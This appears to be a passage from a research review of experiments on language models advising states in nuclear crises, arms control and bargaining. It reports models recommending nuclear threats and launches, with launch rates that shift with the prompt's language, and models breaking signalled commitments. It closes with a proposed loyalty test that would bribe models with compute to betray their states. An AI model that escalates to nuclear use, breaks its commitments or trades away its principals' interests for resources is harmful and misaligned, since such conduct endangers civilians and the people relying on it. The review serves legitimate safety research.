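Newer models look more restrained when they give advice instead of competing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

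In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of responses. The benchmark supports Payne's finding that models readily make nuclear threats, but its models recommended using the weapons far less readily than Payne found.

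Part of the difference comes from how the two studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of games would include it. That is still far below 95 percent, and the rest of the gap probably comes largely from the rules. Each benchmark question involved a single decision, with no opponent, no score and no penalty for choosing peace.

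The same model often gave different advice when Jensen and colleagues repeated a question. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This makes it risky to infer a model's character from a single game, as Payne did when he compared the three games in which a model played itself. It would also be a serious problem for a state relying on such a system in a crisis, since asking again might produce the opposite advice.

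The arms control results matter more for bargaining. When models had to choose between cooperating with an agreement and refusing, the Chinese model GLM-4.7 refused 72 percent of the time and Gemini 69 percent, while ERNIE cooperated 59 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 56 percent. Restraint in a crisis didn't predict cooperation. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused arms control more often than most of the others.

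When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation instead. The earlier theory of commitment depends on such offers, so answer choices that omit them may make models look less willing to cooperate than they are.

### A nuclear strike in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt could change a model's decision. Nine models advised an imaginary nation called Alpha in the last round of a contest with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, and Beta couldn't retaliate. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics.

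Touchent gave each model scenarios in which Alpha was losing, level with the other nation or already well ahead, and ran each scenario 30 times each in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. When Alpha was well ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two nations were level, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, the rates were close, at 97 percent in English and 90 percent in Japanese.

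When Alpha was well ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched 53 percent of the time in English, 13 percent in Japanese, and every time in French and Portuguese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, usually launched in every language.

In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched 93 percent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Without the instruction, the English launch rate was 40 percent, so the instruction itself had a large effect. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up the moral cost of killing millions of people, although the prompt didn't mention it. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings may explain this but couldn't inspect the training data.

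All three studies tested GPT-5.2, and its behaviour differed enormously:

- In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time.
- In Payne's games without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one game out of six.
- In Touchent's contest, it launched in at least 93 percent of runs under every condition.

The Japanese results qualify Payne's claim that the models have distinct strategic personalities, because they suggest that those personalities change with the language and so are not very stable. But they support his broader finding that how a problem is framed can dramatically change a model's behaviour. If the same were true of state-loyal systems, two states using copies of the same model could get different advice simply because their officials spoke different languages.

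### Do models take sides?

Several experiments have found that models favour particular countries. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models neutral descriptions of historical events and conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese views of them. The models favoured some national narratives over others, and telling them to be unbiased had little effect. Jensen and colleagues cite a test using United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia.

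Developers may be creating these preferences unintentionally. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. They asked the models, in English, French and Chinese, to choose one country from each of 28 pairs, and found that the bias came from post-training. The French company Mistral's model favoured France, but only when the question was in French. A government could therefore probably use post-training to give a model a national preference deliberately.

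The text a model learns from can matter too. League and Dawson cite work by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that in countries where the state tightly controls the press, models give answers friendlier to the government when prompted in the country's language.

Assigning a model to a state also changes what it recommends. In the benchmark, models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of responses when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Claude was an exception and recommended them most often for France and Pakistan. Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some rely on early nuclear threats. A quarter of the responses they reviewed advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

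Neither kind of result is evidence of loyalty. A model that favors France in a questionnaire gives up nothing by doing so, and a model that advises North Korea to make threats may only be imitating descriptions of North Korea in its training data. A loyal adviser might tell the same government that its threats were making it less safe. A test of loyalty would have to give the model a way to achieve another of its goals by betraying its state, and none of these studies did that.

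### Can models make deals with each other?

Models can cooperate in simple games, but the results vary with details that shouldn't matter. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reviews an experiment by Proverbio and colleagues in which English prompts led to more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found instead that English prompts produced the most competitive play. It also found that the agent named second in the prompt was often more cooperative. If AI negotiators behaved the same way, they could reach different terms depending on which state the prompt named first.

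*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) tested a version of the tactic of sending a tougher negotiator. Models wrote 75 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to make a third aggressive, a third cooperative and a third neutral. The cooperative and neutral strategies usually began by cooperating and then copied the opponent. The aggressive ones cooperated most with each other, partly because some of them tried cooperation after several rounds of mutual betrayal. Two tough systems might learn to settle in the same way from small, frequent clashes, but not from a war that destroyed one of them.

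Payne's game, in which models signal what they will do, comes closest to testing whether they keep their word in a crisis. Claude kept its word most reliably when little was at stake and least reliably when nuclear weapons were involved, which is when states would most need an agreement to hold. But a signal was only an announcement, and no rule punished a model for breaking it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments were closer to the theory in one respect, because the agents wrote programs and could read each other's code from earlier matches.

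### A more direct test

Superintelligences would differ from these models in ways that matter here. The models played roles in short text games. They couldn't inspect the system they were facing or prove that they would keep a promise, and they were loyal only while a prompt told them to be. Greater intelligence might also remove some of the models' faults, such as misjudging a rival or giving different answers to the same question.

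Sensitivity to instructions may be harder to remove. If a state tells its system to win no matter what, a more capable system may do so more effectively. The experiments are therefore a reason for states to set objectives carefully, even if the results are weak evidence about whether two superintelligences would reach a deal.

League and Dawson propose a first step that would need only a few hundred runs. Researchers would keep the model and scenario fixed, and vary whether the players set their own goals and whether they choose moves from a list. This would help show whether the escalation comes from the model or the game. It wouldn't test loyalty, or the binding promises and shared secrets that the hope for peace depends on.

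To test those, researchers could train two models to serve different imaginary states and give them a dispute with a real bargaining range. The earlier example in which A makes a final offer without knowing how strong B's army is would work well. Theory predicts war in 25 percent of games if B can't prove its strength, and in none if it can do so at no cost. Researchers could compare four versions:

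- The models can only exchange messages.
- B can prove the strength of its army.
- B can prove its strength, but only by also exposing a weak point.
- B exposes the weak point in the same way, but the software enforces any promise the models make.

With 300 games of each version, the researchers could measure a war rate of 25 percent to within about 5 percentage points, compared with about 19 points for 21 games. They could also repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models to see whether wars become rarer as capability grows, which is the trend that matters most for superintelligence.

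The same experiment could test loyalty. Researchers could secretly offer both models more computing power in return for a settlement that hurt their states, and see whether they accepted or reported the offer. They could also estimate each model's goals from its choices. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) does this for eight models, each in six roles, in a simulated crisis over Greenland. Finally, researchers could change the prompts so that each model represented the other state. If a model argued just as hard for its new state, its training would not have made it loyal to the old one.
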